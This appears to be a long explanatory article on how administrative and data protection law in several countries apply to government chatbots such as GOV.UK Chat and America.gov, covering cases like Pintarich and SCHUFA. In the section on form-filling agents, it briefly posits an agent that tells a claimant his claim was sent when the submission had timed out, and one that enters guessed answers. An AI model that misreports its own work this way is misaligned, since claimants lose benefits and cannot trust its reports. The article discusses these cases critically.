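# Government chatbots under administrative law and due process

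## Government chatbots and the law that governs official advice

A government chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions in conversation, by text or voice, on behalf of a government body. People use one to ask about tax, benefits, visas or business rules instead of searching an official website or phoning an office. Older chatbots pick from replies that staff wrote in advance. Most new ones use a large language model, which composes its own text. Administrative law controls how public bodies treat the people they deal with. Legislators and judges developed most of it for officials who decide cases, and courts have only partly settled how far it applies to a program that mostly explains the rules.

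In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman in Leeds has needed help to wash and dress for the past year. She asks a benefits department's chatbot whether she can get Attendance Allowance, a UK payment for people over State Pension age who need that kind of help, and mentions that she has £20,000 in savings. The chatbot replies that she can't, because her savings exceed £16,000. Attendance Allowance has no savings limit, and the £16,000 limit applies to Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. She believes the reply and does not apply.

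Attendance Allowance is normally paid only from the date of the claim, so each week of delay costs her a week's money. Nobody in the department knows that anything has gone wrong. The department has no file on her and has sent her no refusal letter, and no time limit for an appeal has started.

A customer misled by a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, and the company can choose to honour what its chatbot promised, since it sets its own terms and spends its own money. Neither is possible with Attendance Allowance, because only the state pays it and Parliament sets the conditions. Anyone who meets them has an entitlement, meaning a benefit, status or relief that the law gives to whoever satisfies its conditions. The department therefore had no choice about whether to offer her the allowance, and its chatbot gave her a false account of legal rights that the department itself administers.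 Had the chatbot wrongly answered "yes" to a man who did not qualify, staff could not simply have paid him, because the department may spend money only as the statute allows. Wrong answers about tax, visas or business rules can also leave people with a penalty or a refusal. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, gave business owners replies that contradicted the city's own laws.

### Three kinds of chatbot

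How such an error arises, and how easily anyone can find it, depends on the kind of system.

A scripted chatbot matches a user's button press or typed question to one of a fixed list of topics and shows the reply written in advance for that topic. Lawyers can read every reply before the public does, which is probably the design's main legal attraction. It handles questions that span several topics poorly. The woman's question combines her age, a care need and her savings, and a scripted chatbot would most likely show her a general page on Attendance Allowance or find no match. She could still get a wrong "no" from an outdated reply or a bad match, but everyone matched to that topic would get the same answer, and a single edit would correct it.

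In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), staff load official pages, usually cut into short passages, into an index. The software searches the index for the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and passes them to a language model with the question and some standing instructions, such as to use only these passages, link to them, and decline certain subjects. The model then writes a reply that no official has read. A reply is a grounded answer if the retrieved text supports every claim in it. An abstention occurs when the system lacks a reliable basis for an answer and declines to give one, in whole or in part.

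RAG can easily produce the woman's wrong "no". A search for "savings" and "benefit" brings back a passage about Universal Credit, and the model applies that benefit's savings limit to Attendance Allowance. The reply might link to an official page, but it still would not be grounded, because nothing on that page is about Attendance Allowance. Her neighbour might word the question differently and get the right answer, so an official who tried the question once might not see the fault.

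An agent is a chatbot that can also operate other software for the user, for example to sign in to an account, look up a record, or fill in and submit a form. Its mistakes can do more than mislead, since it might enter a wrong date, tick a box that gives up a right, or withdraw a claim. In one respect, though, the woman would be better off with an agent that submitted her application than with a chatbot that talked her out of applying, because the department would then have to decide her claim.

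Real services mix these designs. An agent may use RAG to explain the rules, then switch to a fixed script to take a payment.

### How widely governments use them

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handled about 25 million sessions with chatbots and voicebots (chatbots that people speak to) in the 2025 filing season. Many of those sessions presumably had little to do with legal rules, since people often contact a tax authority just to ask where a refund is. Still, if a hypothetical one in a thousand sessions had ended in a wrong answer that someone acted on, that would have been about 25,000 sessions.

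Britain's main service is newer and far smaller. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit behind the GOV.UK website, quietly opened GOV.UK Chat to users of its phone app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports early figures of more than 15,000 questions from more than 7,800 people, or roughly 300 questions a day. People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The replies draw on GOV.UK's 80,000 pages of guidance. Guidance is an agency's plain-language account of the law and is usually not itself binding law. GDS calls the service the biggest change in how people use government content since GOV.UK opened in 2012.

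GDS limited GOV.UK Chat to helping people find and understand information, and in GDS's words "it does not attempt to provide advice". The chatbot tells users when to check the original guidance, warns them not to share personal information, and filters out any they do share. GDS had security experts, including the government's AI Security Institute, test the system before release. GDS plans to explore a web version and better ways to pass people on to departments they need to contact.

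People ask for help beyond that scope. Under GDS's launch post, one reader applying for British citizenship asked whether the form needed a photograph of the applicant or of the referees. Another had trouble linking an e-visa to an online account and wanted GDS to check the application. General guidance might answer the citizenship question. The e-visa problem needs somebody with access to the file, and a chatbot built to discard personal details can only send the person to the right office.

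On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented America.gov, a website that opens with a chat box. AFP reported in New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) that the administration wants it to become the first stop for Americans who need a federal service, and that Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who is now the government's chief design officer, oversaw its development. According to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026), the National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies buildings, purchasing and technology to other federal agencies, operates it. Gebbia has named Grok and Gemini as the language models behind it, though the site does not display this prominently. Its answers draw on about 29,000 official websites and link to the original pages.

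The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) lists benefits, programmes, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility among the subjects the chatbot covers. Someone who asks about Social Security retirement benefits can learn the minimum age, whether they can file online and which documents to send. Users can speak to it in English, Spanish or French. They can also upload a PDF they received from the federal government and ask questions about it. The upload feature deserves more attention than it got at the launch, because the PDF may well be a refusal letter with an appeal deadline.

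GDS warns users not to enter personal details in GOV.UK Chat, whereas America.gov invites questions that are specific "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", as quoted by Scribner. Yet America.gov also declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. Reporters at Axios, which published Scribner's article, tried one of the site's suggested questions, on how to invest in a child's future. The site first replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described methods that families typically use. A parent could reasonably take those methods as advice despite the disclaimer.

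The White House press release promised an up-to-date answer to any question, but the site did not deliver that even on its first day. Some early replies contradicted the president's claims, including on who won the 2020 election, and by the time Scribner's article appeared that same day, the chatbot had begun to decline some political questions. Operators can evidently change within hours which questions a chatbot will answer, faster than anyone could recall a printed leaflet. It may be hard to find out later what the chatbot would have told a user on a given morning.

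At launch the site could only provide information. Its operators plan to add forms, applications and renewals. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) dates these from 2027, and the site's own page promises them by early that year. The executive order behind the plan, a presidential directive to federal agencies that Trump signed at the launch event, requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the order's main terms. GSA, the National Design Studio and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, must establish a single portal for services. People will prove who they are through Login.gov, the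 government's sign-in service. The order excludes IRS tax filing and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Integration must comply with the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals, and with an OMB memorandum of 31 August 2026.

*Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, a memorandum from OMB's director (Vought, 2026), made Login.gov the universal sign-on for public services online. The memorandum does not cover websites for services used solely by organisations or solely by people acting on behalf of someone else, although agencies may extend Login.gov to them. This gap matters for benefits because a daughter who manages her mother's claim through a service built only for representatives has no assurance of the same sign-on.

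People can ask questions on America.gov without an account, a point speakers stressed at the launch. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), which identifies the directive as Executive Order 14432, contrasts those remarks with the order's Login.gov requirement. Both can be true, since a person might ask anonymously and sign in only to apply. The Login.gov integration is still to come. According to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's top IT official, described it as "one of the biggest things" in the site's second phase.

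### Five demands of administrative law

The countries compared here (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, and Germany and Finland within the European Union) organise their administrative law differently, but five requirements appear in all of them.

A public body broadly needs a legal basis for what it does to people, while a private company may do whatever the law does not forbid. Article 20 of Germany's Basic Law binds the executive to law and justice. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs courts to set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. An official who refused the woman in Leeds because of her savings would be acting without a legal basis, by adding a condition that Parliament did not enact.

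Procedural fairness, which American lawyers call due process, is the duty to give a person notice, a hearing and an impartial decision before or after an official act that affects them. How much process a person gets depends on what they stand to lose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments. The US Supreme Court held that the city must offer a hearing before it cut off payments, because people with nothing else to live on could not wait for one afterwards.

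Someone who receives a refusal usually has a right to reasons as well. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to state the grounds for written administrative acts, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes a similar duty on the Union's institutions. English judges have never recognised a general duty to give reasons, but many statutes create one, and the courts impose one where fairness requires it. Reasons make mistakes easier to catch. If the woman had received a letter citing a £16,000 savings limit, any welfare adviser could have quickly spotted the error.

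Equal treatment means that officials should decide like cases alike and should not disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Section 15 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider equality when they design a service. One reader of the GOV.UK Chat launch post raised a question of this sort, asking what people without a smartphone were supposed to use. GDS answered that the GOV.UK website still works on any device with a browser and that it would look at a web version of the chatbot. The website gives those people the same information, but without the chatbot's help in finding it.

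Lastly, an independent body must be able to review the agency's decisions. A British claimant who is refused usually asks the department to reconsider and can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal can look at many federal decisions afresh and substitute its own. Courts can review the tribunals' decisions, mostly to correct errors of law.

### Rules for decisions, programs that advise

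If the woman had applied and been refused on the same mistaken ground, all five demands would have helped her. She would have had a letter, an explanation, a deadline, a second look by the department and then a tribunal. Because the chatbot put her off applying, she lost the same money but has none of these protections, since the duties apply only to decisions and the department never made one.

Statutes often explicitly tie procedural protections to a formal claim or proceeding. The American Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give prompt notice, normally with brief grounds, when it denies a written application or other request made in connection with an agency proceeding. Few lawyers would call an anonymous chatbot conversation a proceeding, even though the user's question is in writing. The Social Security Act lets a claimant seek review in federal court after a final decision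 that follows a hearing, so someone who never filed a claim cannot use that route.

Some countries legally require authorities to give advice. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act obliges authorities to advise their customers free of charge and to answer questions about their services, and Germany's Social Code gives everyone a right to advice on their rights and duties under it. These duties apply whether or not anybody has made a claim. American and English law have no general equivalent, and a person who receives bad advice there mostly has to fit the complaint into doctrines that judges developed for other purposes.

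Those doctrines developed around two older sources of official advice, leaflets and clerks. A leaflet gives everyone the same text, which lawyers can check before it goes out, but it does not apply the rules to anyone's case. A clerk does, and sometimes gets them wrong, but can mislead only so many people in a day. A chatbot that uses RAG also gives individual replies, but it gives them in writing, to any number of people, and nobody checks them first. Rules that tolerated clerks' occasional errors because such errors were thought to be rare and hard to prove may not suit a system that can repeat one error thousands of times, with each instance provable if the agency keeps its logs.

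The plans for 2027 will make it harder to tell advice from a decision. On a site that both explains a benefit and takes applications, one conversation could begin with a general question, move on to the user's own circumstances and end in a signed form. If the chatbot discourages the user from applying partway through, the user may well understand this as a refusal, but the agency can describe it as information the user was free to ignore.

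## Deciding whether a reply is information, advice or a decision

To work out which legal duties its chatbot triggers, an agency first has to list everything the chatbot can tell people or set in motion, then determine the legal effect of each item. It has to assess the items separately because the law treats an explanation of a rule, a view on the user's own case and a completed form very differently. In its launch post, GDS presents GOV.UK Chat as a source of information and not of advice. That is a sensible aim, but a reply that applies a rule to somebody's circumstances is advice even if the agency labels the service as information.

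Four classes cover most of what these systems do. No statute uses exactly this scheme, though the legal tests below fit it reasonably well.

- General information is an account of the rules that would be the same for anyone who asked.
- Advice applies the rules to facts about the user, but leaves the agency's records and the user's options as they were.
- Filtering or filing changes what happens to an application. The chatbot opens or withholds a form, fills it in, submits it, ranks it or sends it to a particular queue.
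- A decision settles whether the person gets the benefit, permit or refund, so that the matter ends there unless the person challenges it.

To classify a chatbot function as information, advice or a decision, staff can ask whether the output depends on facts about the particular user, whether it changes anything beyond what the user then chooses to do, and whether the agency still has anything to decide.

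### One housing-benefit question, four replies

Suppose a council pays a housing benefit under rules close to Britain's. A tenant who rents from a close relative can get it only if the relative lives elsewhere and the tenancy is genuinely commercial. A man who rents his flat from his sister, who lives in another town, asks the council's chatbot whether he can get the benefit.

| Class | The chatbot's reply | What changes |
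|---|---|---|
| General information | "You can't get housing benefit if you live with a close relative who is your landlord. If they live elsewhere, the tenancy must be on a commercial basis." | Nothing. He has to apply the rule himself. |
| Advice | "Because your landlord is your sister, you do not qualify." | Nothing at the council, but he may never apply. |
| Filtering or filing | "You do not qualify, so I can't open the claim form." | He can't claim through the chatbot. |
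| Decision | "We have refused your claim of 3 March because your landlord is a close relative." | His claim is over unless he challenges the refusal. |

Every reply except the general one contains the same mistake, because the chatbot never asked where the sister lives. But only the refusal of his claim clearly gives him something to appeal.

The classes are harder to separate in practice than in the table. If the chatbot had answered a question about a sister by quoting only the sentence about living with a relative, the user could reasonably have taken it as a "no". Softer wording ("you may not qualify") makes him less likely to give up, but the reply is still advice. Filtering is the easiest class to overlook because it is often done by the software and doesn't appear in the text. For example, a chatbot might show a "start your claim" button only to people it classifies as eligible, and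 reviewers who read transcripts wouldn't notice that other people never saw it.

### A letter that was not a decision

In an Australian case about a letter that no official had read, judges examined in unusual depth what makes an official communication a decision. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The Hobart officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich, then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters. In the letter, sent on 8 December, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January and described the figure as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error and refused to waive more than a very small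 part of the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the natural meaning of the tax office's letter was that Pintarich would clear his whole debt if he paid the lump sum on time. He still lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the waiver and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to grant one. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such a situation unlikely to arise very often. According to Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, the High Court refused permission for a further appeal that October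 because it had too little prospect of success.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. On that test, Pintarich had received his waiver. Kerr thought it would overturn basic principles of administrative law if officials could disown a letter they had sent because it did not match what they were thinking. He added that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, so the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He doubted that such cases would stay rare.

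He looks right on this last point. Taken literally, the majority's test means that nothing a language model writes can be a decision, because nobody has reached a conclusion, and that a system which grants thousands of claims a day decides none of them. Australia partly avoids this by statute. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's own, and the country's social security legislation contains a similar power. Where no such statute applies, the agency can choose which automated letters to honour. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a reason to doubt that traditional doctrines still fit. The majority accepted that their two elements might not suit every issue, so a later court could confine the ruling to the waiver power it concerned.

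Kerr's test would not make every chatbot reply a decision. He gave the example of a dog catcher's tax demand, which anyone could safely ignore. GOV.UK Chat is in roughly the dog catcher's position on housing benefit, because GDS has no power to award it. A council's own chatbot, talking to a signed-in man about a claim the council holds, is much more like the tax officer. If it accidentally wrote "We have refused your claim", Kerr would probably have called that a decision, and the majority would not. The bare advice that he does not qualify would probably not be a decision under either test, at least while he has no claim in progress.

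American federal courts reach a similar result using a different test. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), agency action is final, and so normally open to court review, if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Advice from a chatbot meets neither condition, because the agency will still consider any application from scratch.

### When a score counts as a decision

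Under European data protection law, an output's effect on the person matters more than what an official intended. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need the last of these exceptions.

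The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned OQ down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what information it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

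The Court set out three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. It treated the automation as undisputed. On the effect, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the banks drew "strongly" on the score, it played the determining role, and producing it was already a decision.

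The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its method to the customer, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't know the method. Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in protection and made Article 22 easy to avoid.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions were met. It also noted that the Court relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. That reliance matters for anyone who wants to extend the ruling, because the case might well have gone the other way if lenders had treated the score as one factor among several.

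### Could "you do not qualify" meet the SCHUFA test?

Suppose the man with the sister is in an EU country and has signed in, so the council knows who he is. (On a truly anonymous service the GDPR may not apply, although users often type in enough to identify themselves.) The chatbot tells him he does not qualify.

In one version, the chatbot also writes its conclusion to his file. When he applies anyway, a member of staff sees "not eligible" at the top of the screen. If staff refuse nearly everyone the chatbot has marked this way, the facts are close to SCHUFA on all three conditions. A court might not even need the SCHUFA ruling, because a refusal that staff approve without considering the case has no real human involvement and is arguably itself an automated decision.

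In the other version, the man reads the reply and gives up without applying, and nobody at the council sees it. The reply is clearly automated, and the Court's concept of a decision is probably broad enough to cover it. The difficulty is showing that it has the required effect on him. In SCHUFA, somebody else acted on the score and the borrower could not stop them. Here, only the man himself draws strongly on the output, and he is still free to apply.

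That freedom is worth little if he believes what the council tells him, as he presumably does. The Court's concern about a gap in protection also applies more strongly to him than to OQ, because she at least received a refusal from a lender, while he receives nothing he could contest. Still, he would probably lose under existing case law. The Court tied its reasoning to a situation with three parties, one of whom acted on the score. A ruling that advice becomes a decision whenever people follow it would also cover helplines and online eligibility calculators. The judgment doesn't exclude his argument, though, and a sympathetic court could build on its broad language.

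The phrase "in almost all cases" was a finding of fact, and an agency could produce an equivalent finding from its own records by checking how many people apply within, say, three months of being told "no". A low figure would prove little by itself, since most of those people may really be ineligible. A comparison with people in similar circumstances who received only general information would be better evidence. If 40% of that group applied and half of those applicants succeeded, while only 2% of the people told "no" applied, the agency would find it hard to argue that the reply had no significant effect.

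A filtering reply, in which the chatbot doesn't open the form, is easier to bring within Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a covered decision. Blocking the only online route to a benefit looks similar, particularly for someone who can't easily use a paper form or the phone.

An agency in the EU should arguably worry more about accidental automated decisions than deliberate ones. The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Officials who set out to automate refusals have presumably looked for a law that authorises them, but those who thought they were only giving information won't have done so.

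### The rewritten British test

Britain kept the three conditions but changed their legal effect. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

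Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22C requires safeguards for significant automated decisions that use personal data. Article 22B keeps a tighter rule for sensitive data such as health information. That rule would have mattered to the woman in Leeds, because she told the chatbot that she needed help to wash and dress. If the chatbot's reply was a significant decision, the department could take it without human involvement only with her explicit consent or, in practice, with legal authority and a substantial public interest. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect, so they could settle the status of chatbot eligibility replies without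 waiting for a court.

The most detailed reading so far comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions taken or engage a person's rights. "You do not qualify" fits this definition fairly well, since the model analyses what the man wrote and its reply affects whether he claims. The draft also lists the provision or denial of benefits as a factor in judging whether an effect is significant.

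The same draft excludes systems that apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A scripted chatbot that asks "Does your landlord live with you?" and follows a fixed branch might therefore fall outside the test, while a language model that weighs the man's free text falls inside, even if both tell him the same thing. The regulator probably doesn't intend this for benefits, because the draft elsewhere lists the approval or refusal of a benefit as a standard example of a legal effect. The final text should clarify whether scripted benefits chatbots are covered.

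ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) classes a hospital algorithm that triages incoming patients by urgency, without meaningful human involvement, as automated decision-making. A chatbot that filters housing claims into a fast or a slow queue does something comparable. The stakes are usually lower, though perhaps not for someone facing eviction. The guidance also advises organisations to consider the three conditions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point.

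The ICO recognises human involvement only if a trained person with authority to change the outcome looks at the relevant facts of each case before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count, and neither do ad hoc spot checks. If a council samples fifty chatbot transcripts every Friday, that doesn't add human involvement to the other conversations.

None of this is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported in August that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions was still in preparation. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that many uses outside these articles will still need human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

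### German limits on fully automated acts

German law has a formal category for decisions, the administrative act, which is broadly a measure by which an authority regulates an individual case with direct external effect. German courts generally interpret an official communication as a reasonable recipient would understand it, which is closer to Kerr's approach than to the Australian majority's. The chat message "you do not qualify" would therefore normally be information about the law, whereas "we have refused your claim" regulates the case.

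Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate an administrative act if a legal provision permits it. The authority must also have neither discretion (a choice between outcomes) nor a margin of assessment (a judgement that courts will largely accept, as they do with examination marks). A vague term in the rules doesn't by itself rule out automation, because German courts usually decide for themselves what such a term means. An authority might therefore be able, in principle, to automate the decision on whether the sister's tenancy is commercial, but it would be a poor candidate because the answer depends on the rent, the paperwork and what the two of them really agreed.

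Germany treats housing benefit as a social benefit, so it falls under a different provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. That section allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would otherwise miss. A form with only tick boxes gives people little chance to supply such facts. A chatbot might work better, because people volunteer information in conversation, but only if the software passes on what they write.

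Finland drew a comparable line in 2023 by limiting automated decisions to matters that need no case-by-case consideration, or in which an official has already given it.

A German refusal that breaches these limits may be void, but an unlawful administrative act generally remains effective until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it. Someone who receives a refusal from a chatbot that had no power to issue one should therefore still object within the deadline.

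### Where the EU AI Act puts a benefits chatbot

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, so a chatbot can be high-risk without making a decision. Point 5(a) of its Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Human involvement is central to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change a system's classification under the Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat it as a requirement for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

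The European Commission's *Essential Services* draws fine distinctions in its examples. A system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits is also high-risk. A chatbot that only supplies the case handler with facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt because its task is narrow and procedural. A system that uses anonymised data to match people to support services and pre-fill applications falls outside point 5(a).

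None of these is a chatbot that tells members of the public whether they qualify, and two other examples suggest different answers. The Commission treats a system that sends personalised invitations to health screening as high-risk if it checks eligibility, even though it only sends an invitation. Under the neighbouring rule on credit, however, a support tool that tells applicants how their answers affect the likelihood of approval is not high-risk, provided it plays no part in the formal assessment. The screening example seems closer, because telling someone they do not qualify is hard to describe as anything but an evaluation of their eligibility. An agency that built its chatbot for general information, and instructed it to provide only that, could argue that an occasional reply about a user's eligibility falls outside the system's intended purpose. That defence would be weaker for a service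 that invites users to enter their circumstances.

The European Commission describes these examples as non-exhaustive and open to updates. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft guidelines are not legally binding, although they are the main reference available.

In December 2026 the classification has few immediate consequences. The high-risk duties, which include risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the amended *Article 113* gives that date for Annex III systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision. Older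 high-risk systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030, according to CMS's *EU AI Act developments*. A council that launches its chatbot before the 2027 date could therefore have until 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design.

The transparency duties took effect on time, on 2 August 2026. People must now be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, as Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* sets out. Providers must also mark synthetic content, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The Act's bans on certain practices and a softened duty to support staff's understanding of AI also apply. A council's chatbot must therefore already identify itself as a machine, but the Act's specific accuracy requirements for high-risk systems are still a year away. The GDPR applies throughout.

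### Agents that fill in and file forms

Once a chatbot can submit a form, as the operators of America.gov plan for 2027, the agency has to know whose statement the form is. Benefit and tax forms typically end with a declaration that the answers are true, and the penalties for false answers fall on people. A language model can't take on that liability, so the declaration has to come from the claimant or someone with legal authority to act for them. The chatbot is more like a clerk who writes down a caller's answers.

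Suppose the man tells an agent that he rents from his sister, and the agent opens the claim form. One question is whether the landlord lives in the property. The man hasn't mentioned this, but the agent guesses and enters "yes". If the only final check is the question "Is everything correct?", he could approve an answer he never gave.

A better screen shows each question as worded on the form, with the answer beside it and a note of whether the answer came from his message, the council's records or the model's inference. The software should not submit an inferred answer until he has confirmed it separately. The declaration should come at the end, after he has seen the answers, rather than in a general consent at the start of the chat. He should also get a copy.

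In the Pintarich case, a tax officer typed details into a template and never read the resulting letter, which the tax office was later able to disown. A claimant who submits a form that a chatbot filled in may not have read it either, but people generally can't disown a form they signed by showing that they didn't read it.

Agencies could usefully copy a rule from American commercial law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system can sometimes undo its effect if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The rule covers only the user's own mistakes, and it is state law, so it offers little direct help with a federal benefit. But a correction step is, if anything, more important for an agent that guesses answers than for an ordinary web form.

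Who bears the cost of a chatbot's error depends partly on who supplied the chatbot. Under Britain's Housing Benefit rules, a council generally can't recover an overpayment caused by official error if the claimant did not cause or materially contribute to the mistake and could not reasonably have realised that the payment was too high. A wrong entry by the council's own chatbot looks like an official error, but the council would reply that the claimant contributed to it by confirming the form. A tribunal might well decide the point by looking at the confirmation screen, and the council's case would be much stronger if the screen had clearly shown the answer the chatbot had inferred.

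If the claimant instead used a commercial AI assistant to complete the council's form, the assistant's mistakes would normally count as the claimant's own, much as if a friend had filled it in. Criminal liability is less likely in either case, because the main offences require knowledge or dishonesty. An honest claimant could still have to repay money or lose a benefit for months. The ICO plans dedicated guidance on agentic AI in 2026/27, but data protection guidance won't determine who has to repay a benefit.

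An agent can also fail to file a claim. If it tells the man it has sent his claim when the submission timed out, he will wait for a letter that never comes. The agent should report a claim as submitted only after the benefits system returns a reference number, and it should give him that number.

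## What a person can claim after relying on a wrong answer

Nora has given up work to look after her disabled father. On day 20 of caring for him, she asks a government chatbot how long she has to claim a carer's benefit. It replies that she has 90 days from the date she started caring, but the limit is 60 days. She files on day 75, the agency refuses her claim as late, and she loses benefits worth 4,800 in local currency.

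Suppose she met every other condition, would have filed by day 60 had she known the limit, and saved a copy of the chat. Her chances would still vary a great deal between countries. Without the copy, she might lose in all of them for lack of proof.

| Country | Most promising route | What Nora must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A statutory exception for misinformation, if it covers her benefit | An "officer or employee" misinformed her about her own case, and she filed late because of it | Probably nothing, since a chatbot is not obviously an employee |
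| England | A complaint to the department, then to an ombudsman | Poor administration caused her loss | Quite possibly 4,800, but the ombudsman can't force payment |
| Germany | A claim to the position that correct advice would have secured | The agency advised her wrongly, this made her late, and it can lawfully accept the claim | Probably the full 4,800 |
| Canada | A statutory remedy for erroneous advice, if her benefit has one; otherwise negligence | Erroneous advice cost her the benefit; for negligence, also a duty of care and carelessness | Good for public pensions, uncertain for other benefits |

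### Estoppel against the US government

If a private insurer had told Nora she had 90 days, it would probably have to accept her claim under estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on to their loss. American courts almost never apply estoppel to the federal government.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a federal agent told a farmer that his entire wheat crop qualified for insurance. The regulations excluded the part that had been reseeded, and the mistake came to light only after he had lost the crop. The Supreme Court recognised the hardship but held that courts must observe the conditions Congress sets for spending public money.

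The case closest to Nora's is *Schweiker v. Hansen*, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) reprints in *SSR 81-29c* (1981). In 1974 Hansen spoke for about 15 minutes with a field representative of the SSA, which pays public pensions and disability benefits. She asked about benefits for mothers, and he wrongly told her she was not eligible. He also ignored the instruction in a staff manual to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure. She applied a year later, received the legal maximum of twelve months of back payments, and sued for the earlier months. An appeals court sided with her because she had been eligible all along and had missed only a procedural step. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges must enforce the written-application rule like any other condition for the benefit and that the manual had no legal force. Nora's best argument, that she merely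 missed a deadline, is essentially the same as Hansen's, which the Court rejected.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984, available on FindLaw) did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it required a claimant to show at least reasonable reliance and a real loss. A non-profit home health care provider had asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare payments, whether it could claim certain salaries that a separate federal grant already covered. Travelers said yes, and the provider was overpaid $71,480. The provider showed neither a real loss, because it had to return only money it should never have received, nor reasonable reliance, because it had acted on oral advice from a company it knew could not settle policy.

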